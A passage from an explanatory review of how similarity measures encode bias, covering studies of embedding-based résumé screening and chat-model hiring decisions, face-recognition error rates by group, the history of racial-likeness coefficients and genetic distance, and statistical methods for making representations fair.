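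Résumé length also affected the results. When Wilson and Caliskan cut each résumé to a name and an occupation, the share of race tests with a significant difference rose from 93.7% to 96.2%, and the gaps in selection rates grew. But the differences favoured white names less consistently, with white names preferred in 62.9% of tests and Black names in 33.3%. The name presumably has more influence when there is less text about work, but it need not favour the same group each time.

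Deleting the names would remove only one signal. Wilson and Caliskan cite research by Parasurama and Sedoc, who found that women's résumés more often used words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often used "repaired" and "competed". Isley and colleagues could still predict gender from redacted applications.

### How large is the effect?

The percentage of significant tests measures how often a model favours a group, but not by how much. A test with enough data will detect even a slight preference. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with four other embedding models in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*. When they tested each job posting separately, 3.66% of the tests found an uneven mix of groups near the top. When they pooled the same rankings by occupation, as Wilson and Caliskan had done, each test had more data and the share rose to 30.68%.

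Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, used the 2024 data to measure the size of the effect. For one of the models, GritLM, they took the top 50 résumés in each ranking of résumés with white and Black men's names, and divided the lower of the two groups' selection rates by the higher. Under the four-fifths rule, which US regulators have used since 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. The average ratio was 0.763, and 55.41% of rankings fell below 0.8.

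Those figures are less alarming than they sound, because random selection also produces low ratios. If 50 people were drawn at random from a large pool with equal numbers from each group, the ratio would average about 0.81 and fall below 0.8 in 48% of draws. The comparison is rough, because copies of the same résumé are not ranked independently, but it suggests that the typical shortlist of 50 was only a little more uneven than chance would produce.

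Some shortlists were far more uneven. The lowest ratio was 0.042, a split of 48 to 2, which random selection would almost never produce. The ratio does not show which group was favoured, but all 27 of the original tests favoured white men over Black men. The evidence therefore suggests a consistent bias that is modest in most rankings and extreme in a few.

The share of rankings that count as discriminatory also depends on the cut-off. It falls to 20.72% when the cut-off is 0.666 instead of 0.8, compared with about 12% for the lottery. Wilson and colleagues chose 0.666 because they took a split of 30 to 20 to be the smallest statistically significant disparity in a list of 50, but the usual chi-square test requires a split of at least 32 to 18.

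### Edits that have nothing to do with race or sex

A name can affect a résumé's ranking for reasons unrelated to the group the name suggests. To check for this, Seshadri and colleagues measured how often a résumé dropped off a shortlist after a small edit. They used 525 generated résumés, 1,175 from a public collection, and 154 job postings. On average, replacing the name on a generated résumé with one associated with another race or sex removed the résumé from the top five 45.75% of the time.

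They then replaced names with others from the same group that were about equally common in text, and résumés dropped out almost as often. When they replaced line breaks with spaces, Mistral's embedding model dropped 72.76% of the résumés in its top five, more than when they changed names. Even ten small typos had some effect. The generated résumés were mostly for technology jobs and resembled one another, which probably made their scores close and their ranks easy to change.

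Counting the résumés that drop out cannot alone distinguish bias from general instability. Comparing opposite name changes gives better evidence, because a model that was merely unstable would drop about as many résumés in either direction. With Mistral's model, changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63.28% of résumés from the top five, while the opposite change removed 27.93%. The other three models were more sensitive to changes from a woman's name to a man's. Those three also dropped more résumés when a white name was changed to a Black one than the reverse.

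Seshadri and colleagues also added awards, clubs and volunteering that suggested the same group as the name. This raised the drop-out rate by 16.41 percentage points for changes from white to Black, but by only 2.90 points for changes from Black to white. Random instability would not explain this asymmetry.

The favoured group varied between models. In the top 10% of résumés, white women were most often the largest group under Cohere's model, and white men under Mistral's. A finding about one embedding model is therefore weak evidence about another, so an employer would have to test the one it uses.

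### Yes-or-no decisions

The results change again when a chat model makes the decision. Gao and colleagues asked 14 chat models to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether they would invite a candidate to a telephone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for names associated with Black or white Americans.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, returned "yes" for white-associated names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black-associated names. That gap is somewhat larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

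Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train discrimination out of models first overcorrected the old bias and then brought some models close to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this sequence, since GPT-4o mini slightly favoured Black names and GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant gap. But the claim about older models rests on just one of them. Swapping names showed that names caused the gaps within each model. Because the experiment did not vary the training, it cannot show what caused the differences between models.

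A yes-or-no test can also miss a preference that a ranking would reveal. Suppose a model scores two copies of a résumé at 0.71 and 0.70 and accepts any score above 0.5. Both candidates get an interview, but if there is only one place, the first candidate always gets it. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer to both members of 94% of its pairs, and a ranking would have put one member of each of those pairs first unless they tied. Gao and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with a race gap in embedding rankings, especially since the two kinds of model are trained differently.

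### Measuring the embeddings directly

Researchers can also look for bias in the embeddings themselves, without ranking anyone. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, compared six embedding models of the kind recruiters use for matching. One test used 99,000 biographies from 28 professions. For each profession, Yadav averaged the cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies and treated a lower average as a sign of more gender bias.

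The average was 0.776 for the original version of one model. It fell to 0.599 after *knowledge distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs. After the same model was trained to classify pairs of texts as relevant or irrelevant, the average was 0.764, which was not a significant change.

But the average can fall for reasons unrelated to gender. Training may spread all the biographies further apart. Yadav's measure does not correct for this, although maximum mean discrepancy does. When Yadav subtracted the average vector or removed the leading directions, the effect of distillation became unstable and sometimes reversed.

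The other test compared a sentence's cosine similarity to a stereotyped ending with its similarity to one that contradicted the stereotype. After distillation, the difference between the two rose from 0.0018 to 0.0129 for professions but fell from 0.0094 to about zero for race. Yadav concludes that distillation increases bias, but the evidence is weak. The differences are small, the 24 comparisons had no correction for multiple testing, and nobody checked whether any applicant's rank would change.

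Yadav's warning against treating pairs of biographies as independent observations is better supported. An early version of the analysis did this, with up to about 290 million pairs in one profession, and found overwhelming statistical significance for a difference of only 0.0046. Each biography appears in thousands of pairs, so there were far fewer independent observations than pairs.

### Resemblance to current employees

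*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines real applicants, whereas the experiments above used invented candidates or none. They applied to employers that used Pymetrics, an assessment in which people play short computer games. According to the paper, Pymetrics has at least 50 of an employer's current staff play the games, then trains a classifier to distinguish their results from randomly chosen profiles. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) describes a similar comparison with an employer's top performers.

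A Pymetrics recommendation depends partly on resemblance to people already in the job. Its classifier learns which traits separate staff from other people and weights them accordingly, which a plain similarity score like a cosine does not do. Those traits may help somebody do the job, or they may only reflect whom the employer hired before. Pymetrics checks its game measures for differences between protected groups and has published the software it uses for this.

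Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) summarises results for 3.4 million people who sent 4 million applications to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers. The researchers applied the four-fifths rule to each position and found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to at least one position where the software disadvantaged their group. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group, 40,000 more of their applications would have advanced.

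The disparity disappeared when the researchers pooled all the positions. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each position fails the four-fifths rule, but the combined figures look perfect because pooling cancels tilts that run in opposite directions. In the résumé tests, the tilts mostly ran in the same direction, so pooling made small ones easier to detect. Whether to pool matters in practice because New York City's guidance on its hiring-algorithm law appears to tell auditors to pool across positions and employers (Fortune, 2026).

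The researchers also found that people who applied to several positions were rejected by all of them more often than if each decision were independent. Of those who applied to four, 10% got no recommendation. Stanford HAI contrasts this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, where rejections from every firm were no more common than independent decisions would produce.

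The contrast is suggestive, but the applicants in the earlier experiment were fictitious. Real people differ in abilities that matter for many jobs, so even accurate assessments would reject some of them repeatedly. The same limit applies to the racial disparities. Data on real applicants show what happened to them, which name-swapping experiments cannot do. But the applicants' race and how they played the games were not randomly assigned, so the study cannot establish whether a gap comes from the games, the choice of employees to imitate, or differences among the people who applied.

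### How one threshold gives groups different error rates

Face recognition is easier to check than résumé screening, because two photographs either show the same person or they do not, while nobody knows for certain which applicant in a résumé test deserved the job.

A face-recognition system computes a *match score* from the embeddings of two photographs and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. Even after contrastive training, photographs of different people can get fairly high scores. A *false match* occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and a *missed match* occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it.

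Suppose similarity scores between different people in group A follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. In group B the standard deviation is the same but the mean is 0.2, so the system scores different people in B as slightly more alike. Scores for two photographs of the same person have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups.

| Threshold | False matches per 10 million pairs in A | False matches per 10 million pairs in B | Missed matches, both groups |
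|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 317 | 13,499 | 0.13% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 317 | 2.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 3 | 15.9% |

At a similarity threshold of 0.5, people in group B get 43 times as many false matches as people in group A, although the system recognises both groups equally well when the photographs show the same person. The average score for photographs of different people differs by only 0.1 between the groups, but false matches come from the high end of each distribution, where a small shift greatly changes the number of scores above the threshold.

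Raising the threshold to 0.6 lowers group B's false-match rate to what group A's was before, but the system then misses about 17 times as many true matches. The ratio between the two groups' false-match rates grows from 43 to about 110 even though both groups get far fewer false matches, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to which threshold does less harm.

False matches become more likely when a photograph is searched against a database. Suppose police compare a photograph with 10,000 photographs of other people from the same group, and that the errors are independent. At a threshold of 0.5, the chance of at least one false match is 27% in A and practically 100% in B. Raising the threshold to 0.6 lowers the chance to 0.3% in A and 27% in B. A group with more photographs in the database also offers more chances for a false match.

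### False matches in government tests

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*. False-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. In good-quality application photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were also higher for women than for men. Rates of missed matches varied much less, usually by a factor below three.

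Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false-match rates for East Asian faces. Since all the algorithms processed the same photographs, image quality cannot fully explain the gaps. A likely reason is that these developers trained on more East Asian faces, but NIST did not examine the training data or test that explanation. The gaps also varied greatly between algorithms, and some search algorithms had no detectable gap in false matches. The 2019 figures are for systems of that time, and NIST has continued to publish error rates by group for newer ones.

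Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm that police used to search photographs in the Police National Database, and the government published the results in December 2025. The laboratory measured how often a search for somebody who was not in the database nevertheless returned a match. At one of the lower thresholds it tested, the rates were:

| Person in the photograph | Searches that returned a false match |
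|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The combined rate for Black people hides a large difference by sex, with the rate for women about 25 times that for men. Like the NIST test, this one shows how a particular algorithm behaves at a particular threshold. It doesn't explain why the algorithm gives higher scores to pairs of different Black women, or measure how often an officer checking the suggested match would notice the mistake.

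The Guardian reported in December 2025 that the National Police Chiefs' Council had learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Those percentages don't show how many of the lost matches were correct, which the police would need to know to judge how much the higher threshold had hurt their investigations. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias in independent tests, and that it would begin trials in early 2026.

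## How has measured likeness between human populations depended on the traits chosen?

How alike two populations appear depends on which traits a researcher compares and which people the researcher samples. Researchers therefore can't check whether two populations are alike in the way they can check whether two photographs show the same person. Anthropologists ran into this problem early in the twentieth century, when they tried to express the likeness of whole populations in a single number.

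### Pearson's coefficient of racial likeness

The British statistician Karl Pearson devised such a number for collections of skulls. Given m measurements, such as length and breadth, of n₁ skulls from one group and n₂ from another, the *coefficient of racial likeness* is

C = (1/m) × Σ [n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × (d / s)² − 1

Here d is the difference between the groups' averages on a measurement, s is that measurement's standard deviation, and Σ sums over all m measurements. C should be close to 0 if both samples come from the same population, and a higher C means less likeness, despite the coefficient's name.

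The coefficient of racial likeness, C, grows with the number of skulls measured, even when the difference between the groups stays the same. If two groups differ by half a standard deviation on every measurement, C is 10 × 0.25 − 1 = 1.5 with 20 skulls from each group and 50 × 0.25 − 1 = 11.5 with 100 from each. The larger sample gives stronger evidence that a difference exists, and C therefore reflects both the strength of that evidence and the size of the difference. In *Note on standardisation of method of using the coefficient of racial likeness*, Pearson (1928) proposed a correction for sample size and advised that a coefficient below 3 probably does not mark a real racial difference.

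C also treats each correlated measurement as new information. Suppose the two groups of 100 differ only in skull length, by half a standard deviation, and match on nine other measurements. C is then 12.5/10 − 1 = 0.25. If the researcher replaces four of the nine with slightly different measures of skull length, C rises to 62.5/10 − 1 = 5.25, well above Pearson's cut-off. Pearson advised researchers to avoid highly correlated traits, which left the problem to the judgement of whoever chose the measurements.

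### Mahalanobis and the castes of Bengal

In 1920 the zoologist Nelson Annandale asked the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis to analyse measurements of Anglo-Indians in Calcutta, people of mixed European and Indian descent. Mahalanobis wanted to know which Indian groups they most resembled. Mahalanobis (1931), in *Analysis of Head length*, recalls taking about 30 castes and tribes from an earlier survey by the colonial official Herbert Risley, and calculating Pearson's coefficient between them and both the Anglo-Indians and seven Bengal castes. Among the difficulties he lists is the need for a suitable formula. His own measure first appeared in a paper of 1925, which The Wire, an Indian news site, quotes as calling it "caste distance". Its general form, published in 1936, is

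D² = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂)

The vectors μ₁ and μ₂ contain the two groups' trait averages. Σ is now the covariance matrix, a table of how much each trait varies within the groups and how the traits vary together. Sample size does not appear in the formula, so measuring more people makes an estimate of D² more precise but does not steadily increase it.

For two traits with correlation ρ, on which the groups differ by a and b standard deviations, the formula becomes

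D² = (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose height and arm length have a correlation of 0.8. If one group's averages are one standard deviation above another's on both traits, D² is 0.4/0.36 ≈ 1.1, while the plain sum of squared differences is 2. D² is smaller because tall people usually have long arms, so the second trait adds little. If the first group is instead one standard deviation taller but has arms one standard deviation shorter, D² is 3.6/0.36 = 10, because that combination is unusual.

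D² corrects for repeated traits but not for missing ones. Suppose groups X and Y have the same average height but differ by 1.5 standard deviations in average nose breadth, while X and Z differ by one standard deviation in average height and have the same average nose breadth. On height alone, Y is closer to X, with a D² of 0 against 1 for Z. If the researcher adds nose breadth and the two traits are uncorrelated, Z is closer, with a D² of 1 against 2.25 for Y.

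According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, Mahalanobis concluded that the Anglo-Indians' Indian ancestors came mainly from Bengal and Punjab, and more often from higher castes than lower ones. He treated similar body measurements as evidence of shared descent. But height also depends on childhood nutrition, so Anglo-Indians could have resembled higher castes partly because both were better fed.

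### From distances to ranks

D² is symmetric, so it cannot by itself rank one group above another. But the people who collected and used such measurements often already had a ranking in mind. Risley had claimed that a caste's social status rose as its members' noses became narrower. In 1925 Pearson and Margaret Moul used measurements of Jewish immigrant children in London to argue that the immigrants were on average inferior to the native population. They published the work in *Annals of Eugenics*, which Pearson had founded.

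The better formula did not remove this bias. In *Measuring Race, Space and the Citizen*, Gould (2024) studies the surveys of castes in northern India that Mahalanobis and the anthropologist D. N. Majumdar conducted in the 1940s, and argues that their measures of distance favoured Brahmanical ideas of hierarchy. A table of distances becomes a ranking when a reader measures every group from the Brahmins, but nothing in the formula justifies using them as the reference point.

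### How many genes?

Genetic data seemed to offer a less arbitrary list of traits. In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin used 17 genes for blood groups and enzymes to measure how much human variation lies between races. *Diversity and its causes* reports that 85.4% lay within populations and 6.3% between the seven races he compared, which leaves about 8% between populations of the same race. *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity* recounts that he had to decide which peoples to include and where one race ended, and that he wrote "the boundary line must be arbitrary". He gave every population equal weight, which he expected to favour finding differences between groups. Later studies with far more genes have found similar proportions.

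Lewontin's percentages are averages over single genes, so they don't measure how alike two people are overall. Witherspoon, Wooding and colleagues (2007), in *Genetic similarities within and between human populations*, measured how often two people from different populations are genetically more alike than two people from the same one. Among Africans, Europeans and East Asians, this happened nearly a third of the time with 10 *loci* (positions in the genome where people differ), about 20% of the time with 100 and about 10% with 1,000. With many thousands of loci, it never happened if the populations were geographically separated.

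A small number of genetic loci can be enough to tell which population a person comes from. Using 50 loci, Witherspoon and colleagues misclassified only three of 165 Africans and Europeans, although many pairs of people from different populations were still more alike than pairs from the same population.

A simple model shows how both results can hold. Suppose each person carries one copy of each locus, and each locus has two variants, one with a frequency of 60% in population P and 40% in Q. Two people from the same population differ at 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of loci on average, while two people from different populations differ at 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. The gap is only 4 percentage points, the square of the 0.2 difference in frequency. A classifier instead counts how many of a person's variants are the ones more common in P. This count averages 60% of loci for members of P and 40% for members of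 Q, a gap of 20 percentage points.

| Loci | Pair from different populations more alike than pair from the same one | People misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 27% |
| 100 | 29% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 4% | almost none |

(Ties count as half.) The classifier does better because it uses the population averages, which a comparison between two people ignores.

The relevant row of the table depends on the purpose. Witherspoon and colleagues point out that a trait controlled by a dozen or fewer loci should overlap substantially between populations, even if whole-genome data separate them completely. A doctor predicting how a patient will respond to a drug therefore learns more from the few genes that affect the response than from the patient's overall genetic similarity to a population.

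Average dissimilarity can be lower between two populations than within one of them. Suppose a variant has a frequency of 60% in P and 90% in Q. At that locus, two members of P differ 48% of the time and two members of Q differ 18% of the time, while a member of P and a member of Q differ 42% of the time. Liu, Ahsan and colleagues (2023), in *When is the allele-sharing dissimilarity between two populations exceeded ...*, prove that the average between two populations cannot be lower than the averages within both.

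Two measures may give different answers about which populations are further apart, even with the same data. The usual measure, F_ST, is roughly the share of genetic variation that lies between groups (0.04 in the model with frequencies of 60% and 40%). *On the Apportionment of Population Structure* reports that F_ST was four times as high between the Maya of Mexico and the Surui of Brazil as between the Adygei of the Caucasus and the Uygur of western China. But some pairs of one Maya and one Surui person were more alike than pairs from the same population, while no Adygei and Uygur pairs were.

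Changing the loci can change the distances between populations without changing their order. *Human-Genetic Ancestry Inference and False Positives in Forensic Familial Searching* compares four broad regional groups using 791 loci and then using the 13 that American police laboratories used to identify people. All six distances between groups were smaller with the 13 loci and their order stayed the same, but they shrank by different proportions. The smallest distance fell by about half, from 0.027 to 0.013, while another fell only from 0.057 to 0.053.

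### Where the variants came from

Until sequencing became cheap, most studies tested only a fixed list of variants on a commercial chip. The chip makers first had to find those variants, usually in a small *discovery panel* of people. *Modeling SNP array ascertainment with Approximate Bayesian Computation for demographic inference* describes how the HapMap project, which started with people of African, European and Asian descent, supplied many of them. HapMap's purpose was to find genes behind common diseases, so it favoured variants of intermediate frequency. Researchers later used the same chips to compare populations. The chips were badly suited to this because they miss variants that are common in one population but rare or absent in the panel.

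Suppose populations P and Q are equally diverse. At 100 sites only P varies, at another 100 only Q varies, and at a third 100 both do. At each site where a population varies, its two variants are equally common. A chip maker compares two copies of the genome from P and keeps only the sites where they differ. On average, the two copies differ at half of the sites that vary in P, so the chip has 50 sites where only P varies and 50 where both do, but none where only Q varies.

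| Average difference between two people (one copy each) | All 300 sites | The chip's 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Both from P | 33% | 50% |
| Both from Q | 33% | 25% |
| One from each | 50% | 50% |

On the chip, P appears twice as diverse as Q, and two members of P appear no more alike than a member of P and a member of Q, but neither is true of the 300 sites.

The real effect is usually less extreme, and researchers can reduce it. One method, *pruning*, removes variants that people tend to inherit together. *Efficiency of different strategies to mitigate ascertainment bias when using SNP panels* tested several remedies on chickens and found that pruned chip data gave results close to those from whole genomes, though some bias remained. Sequencing the whole genome avoids the discovery panel, but researchers must still choose whose genomes to sequence.

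### Who is on the plot

Geneticists often plot populations on the first two principal components, the combinations of genetic variants along which the sampled people vary most. The plot therefore depends on who is sampled. If three populations are equally distant from one another and a researcher samples 100 people from A, 100 from B and 10 from C, the first component runs from A to B and accounts for 87.5% of the variation between the groups. C falls exactly halfway between A and B on that component, as if its members were a mixture of the two. If the researcher instead samples 100 people from A, 10 from B and 100 from C, B falls halfway between A and C and appears to be the mixture.

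The statistician Gil McVean showed in 2009 how people's positions on principal component analysis (PCA) plots follow from the average time since pairs of people shared an ancestor, and how uneven sampling distorts those positions. In *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* (2022), Elhaik tested the method on twelve common uses, with human data and with colours standing in for populations, and concluded that researchers can easily manipulate it to produce the outcome they want.

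The tests are good evidence against inferring a population's history from one plot, but weaker evidence against the method itself, because the distortion is predictable. A researcher can sample the groups equally, look at further components, or compute the axes from one set of people and then place others on them. None of these steps makes the results neutral, but a conclusion that holds under all of them is unlikely to come from uneven sampling alone.

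Sampling also affects whether human variation looks like separate clusters or gradual change. In 2002 a team reported that software had grouped people from around the world largely by continent. Serre and Pääbo argued in *Evidence for Gradients of Human Genetic Diversity Within and Among Continents* that the study's design had influenced this result, and they found gradients when people were sampled more evenly across the globe. In reply, Ramachandran, Zhao and colleagues, including some of the original team, analyzed more loci in 2005 and still found clusters, which they traced to small jumps in genetic distance across barriers such as oceans and the Himalayas. The two findings are compatible because most of the change is gradual, but software can detect quite small jumps with enough loci.

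### The All of Us figure

*Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (Bick, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) described 245,388 genomes from a US government project that aims to recruit at least a million people. One figure showed participants as points, coloured by the race and ethnicity they had reported, in clusters with clear gaps between them. The positions came from *UMAP* (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which reduces data to two dimensions by keeping close neighbours together while distorting larger distances.

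Critics objected to both the gaps and the colours. Ewan Birney, a geneticist who helps run the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, told Kozlov (2024, *‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race*) that many people would take such figures as support for the view that race and ethnicity align closely with genetics. *Genetic drivers of heterogeneity* (2024) quotes Birney as writing that the distinctness of the clusters was "an artefact/feature of UMAP". Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, give a mathematical reason to doubt the gaps, which is that UMAP can place points that are close in the original data far apart on the plot, exaggerating the separation between clusters.

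UMAP received no race labels, so the match between colours and islands reflects some real association between reported race and genetic similarity. But readers cannot trust the empty space between islands. In April 2024 the project's head, Josh Denny, called the figure a mistake and said a revision was under way.

Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025), in *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, reanalysed 230,016 unrelated participants using about 2 million variants, ten times as many as the original analysis of ancestry. They used principal components, arguing that a linear method suits people of mixed descent, whose variant frequencies are weighted averages of their ancestors'. The results showed gradients instead of separate clusters. About 93% of the genetic variation lay within the racial and ethnic groups, and the average F_ST between groups was 0.042, close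 to the value for a simple model of two groups in which a variant has frequencies of 60% and 40%.

The averages also hide wide variation. Participants who identified as Hispanic or Latino had on average 50% European, 31% Native American and 13% African ancestry, but the standard deviations were 17 to 23 percentage points. Average African ancestry in this group also ranged from 3.9% in New Mexico to 31.5% in New York. A researcher who used "Hispanic" as a stand-in for genetic similarity would therefore describe different mixtures of ancestry in different places.

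### Similar to which reference group?

In its 2023 report, *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research*, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine advised geneticists not to use race as a proxy for genetic variation, and to explain why they chose whatever labels they used. For most kinds of genetic study, it recommended describing people by *genetic similarity*, a measured resemblance to other people or to a reference sample. It allowed that studies of how racism affects health may need to use race.

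The case for describing people by genetic similarity instead of ancestry is that similarity is what the researcher measured. "African ancestry" implies a claim about history and covers a whole continent. "Genetically similar to the Yoruba sample from Ibadan in the 1000 Genomes Project" identifies the reference group, so another researcher can repeat the comparison or try a different reference.

But researchers who use the new term must still choose loci, a formula and a sample, and reference collections have gaps. Gouveia and colleagues found that two widely used collections did not cover the mixtures of ancestry of many All of Us participants. Software can report which reference sample is closest to such a person even if none is close. Researchers who want separate groups must also choose where to divide a continuous measure, and the resulting groups can reproduce the old categories under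 new names.

Researchers have followed the advice in the National Academies' report unevenly. All of Us helped to fund the report before publishing the disputed figure, and *What it means to abandon race in science?* (Yudell and Hammonds, 2024) discusses the criticism of that figure alongside the report's advice. *Intersection of rare pathogenic variants from TCGA in the All of Us* acknowledges the limits of continental labels but still assigns each participant to the most likely of six ancestry groups. To keep those groups as large as possible, the study left out the "Other" label that All of Us provides for people who don't clearly belong to any of the six. Someone with a 40% likelihood for one group and 35% for another would therefore count fully as a member of the first.

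Some grouping is useful in practice. Gouveia and colleagues found that groups based on predicted ancestry were more uniform than groups based on reported race, which helps when researchers look for links between genes and disease. The continental groups were still too broad, because West-Central African and East African ancestry had opposite associations with body mass index. A study that combined them as "African" could miss both.

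## Can a representation be corrected so that its scores are fair?

An employer that buys an embedding model usually can't rebuild it, so engineers have developed ways to correct the vectors it produces. They have also developed ways to train new models with the correction built in. Most of these methods aim at *demographic parity*, which requires a decision rule to accept the same share of each group. Removing all information about sex from an embedding would guarantee parity between men and women. Isley and colleagues rejected demographic parity as a goal for admissions, but even where it is the right goal, a correction may fail to achieve it.

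### Projecting out a direction

The simplest correction finds the direction in the embedding that best predicts the protected attribute and flattens the data along it. If w is that direction, each vector x becomes

x′ = x − (⟨w, x⟩ / ⟨w, w⟩) w

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, and men tend to have a higher first coordinate and a lower second one, so w = (1, −1). Mia is at (1, 3), Olga at (2, 4) and Noah at (3, 1). For Mia, ⟨w, x⟩ = −2 and ⟨w, w⟩ = 2, so she moves to (1, 3) + (1, −1) = (2, 2). Noah also moves to (2, 2), and Olga moves to (3, 3). With the Gaussian kernel at σ = 2, their scores change as follows:

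| Pair | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Mia and Olga | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Mia and Noah | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Olga and Noah | 0.29 | 0.78 |

After the projection, Mia's nearest neighbour is Noah instead of Olga. The projection has also removed all other information along the direction w. If nurses with more night-shift experience also tend to have a higher first coordinate and a lower second one, Mia and Noah may differ in that experience, but no later step can detect the difference.

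A real embedding has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and one projection rarely removes the whole signal. Engineers therefore fit a new predictor to the projected data, remove its direction too, and repeat. This is *iterative null-space projection*. Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2026), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, carry out the same procedure in a kernel's feature space, even an infinitely long one, by editing the table of similarity scores. Their update amounts to

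k′(x, y) = k(x, y) − m(x)m(y) / c

Here m(x) is a regression's prediction of the protected attribute for person x, and c is the squared length of the direction removed. Removing the direction makes two people more alike if their predictions have opposite signs and less alike if they have the same sign. In the small example, the inner product of Mia and Noah rises from 6 to 6 − (−2 × 2)/2 = 8.

Störck and colleagues tested the method on protected attributes that vary continuously. When they predicted incomes in Montana and protected age, their method combined with support vector regression generally gave the best trade-off between error and fairness. When they predicted crime rates in American communities and protected the percentage of Black residents, two rival methods did better on one fairness measure at the strongest settings. On the income data, they also compared kernel projection with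 linear projection. After enough rounds, linear projection kept raising the error without making the predictions fairer, while kernel projection still improved fairness but raised the error somewhat.

Linear projection stops making progress because two groups can have the same average and still differ, as in the earlier job-tenure example. Suppose that after projection half the women are at 1 and half at 5 on the remaining axis, while all the men are at 3. Position on that axis then has zero covariance with sex. In *PLS-Based Approach for Fair Representation Learning*, De-Diego, Perez Suay and colleagues (2025) repeat a result by Belrose and colleagues that zero covariance is equivalent to demographic parity for every linear classifier. The equivalence holds for a classifier's average raw score, but not for decisions made with a cut-off. If the employer accepts everyone above 4, it accepts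 half the women and none of the men.

### Adversaries and dependence penalties

*Adversarial training* builds the correction into the model. One network produces the representation, a second uses it for the task, and a third, the adversary, predicts the protected attribute from it. The engineer trains the adversary to predict accurately, and trains the first network to produce representations that improve performance on the task but make the adversary less accurate. A weight ρ sets how much the second goal counts.

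In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) used records from the 1994 US census, known as the Adult dataset, to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned that much.

| Weight ρ | Overall error | Gap between the shares of men and women predicted to earn $50,000 | Men's and women's error rates, added |
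|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 18.9 points | 27.5% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 11.3 points | 28.6% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 3.2 points | 29.5% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 2.8 points | 36.0% |

Raising ρ to 5 removed most of the gap and added less than one error per 100 people. Raising it from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 errors per 100 but hardly narrowed the gap.

The weakness of adversarial training is that it defeats one particular adversary, and another network might still find the signal. A dependence penalty avoids the contest by measuring how strongly the representation and the protected attribute are related. The usual measure is the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC). Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, estimate it from n people as

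HSIC = (1/n²) × trace(KHLH)

K is the table of similarity scores between people's representations, and L is the same kind of table for their protected attributes, for example with 1 for two people of the same sex and 0 otherwise. H is a matrix that centres a table so that each row and column averages zero. The trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, here equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two centred tables. HSIC is therefore high when people with similar representations tend to share the protected attribute.

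Take two women at 1 and 5 and two men at 3. With the linear kernel for position, HSIC is 0 because the two groups have the same average. With the Gaussian kernel at σ = 2, it is about 0.044, so the penalty detects a difference that the linear projection missed. For two groups of equal size and this choice of L, HSIC is the squared maximum mean discrepancy divided by 8. If both kernels are characteristic, the true HSIC is zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent, but an engineer can only estimate it from a sample.

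### FairSplit and KINDER

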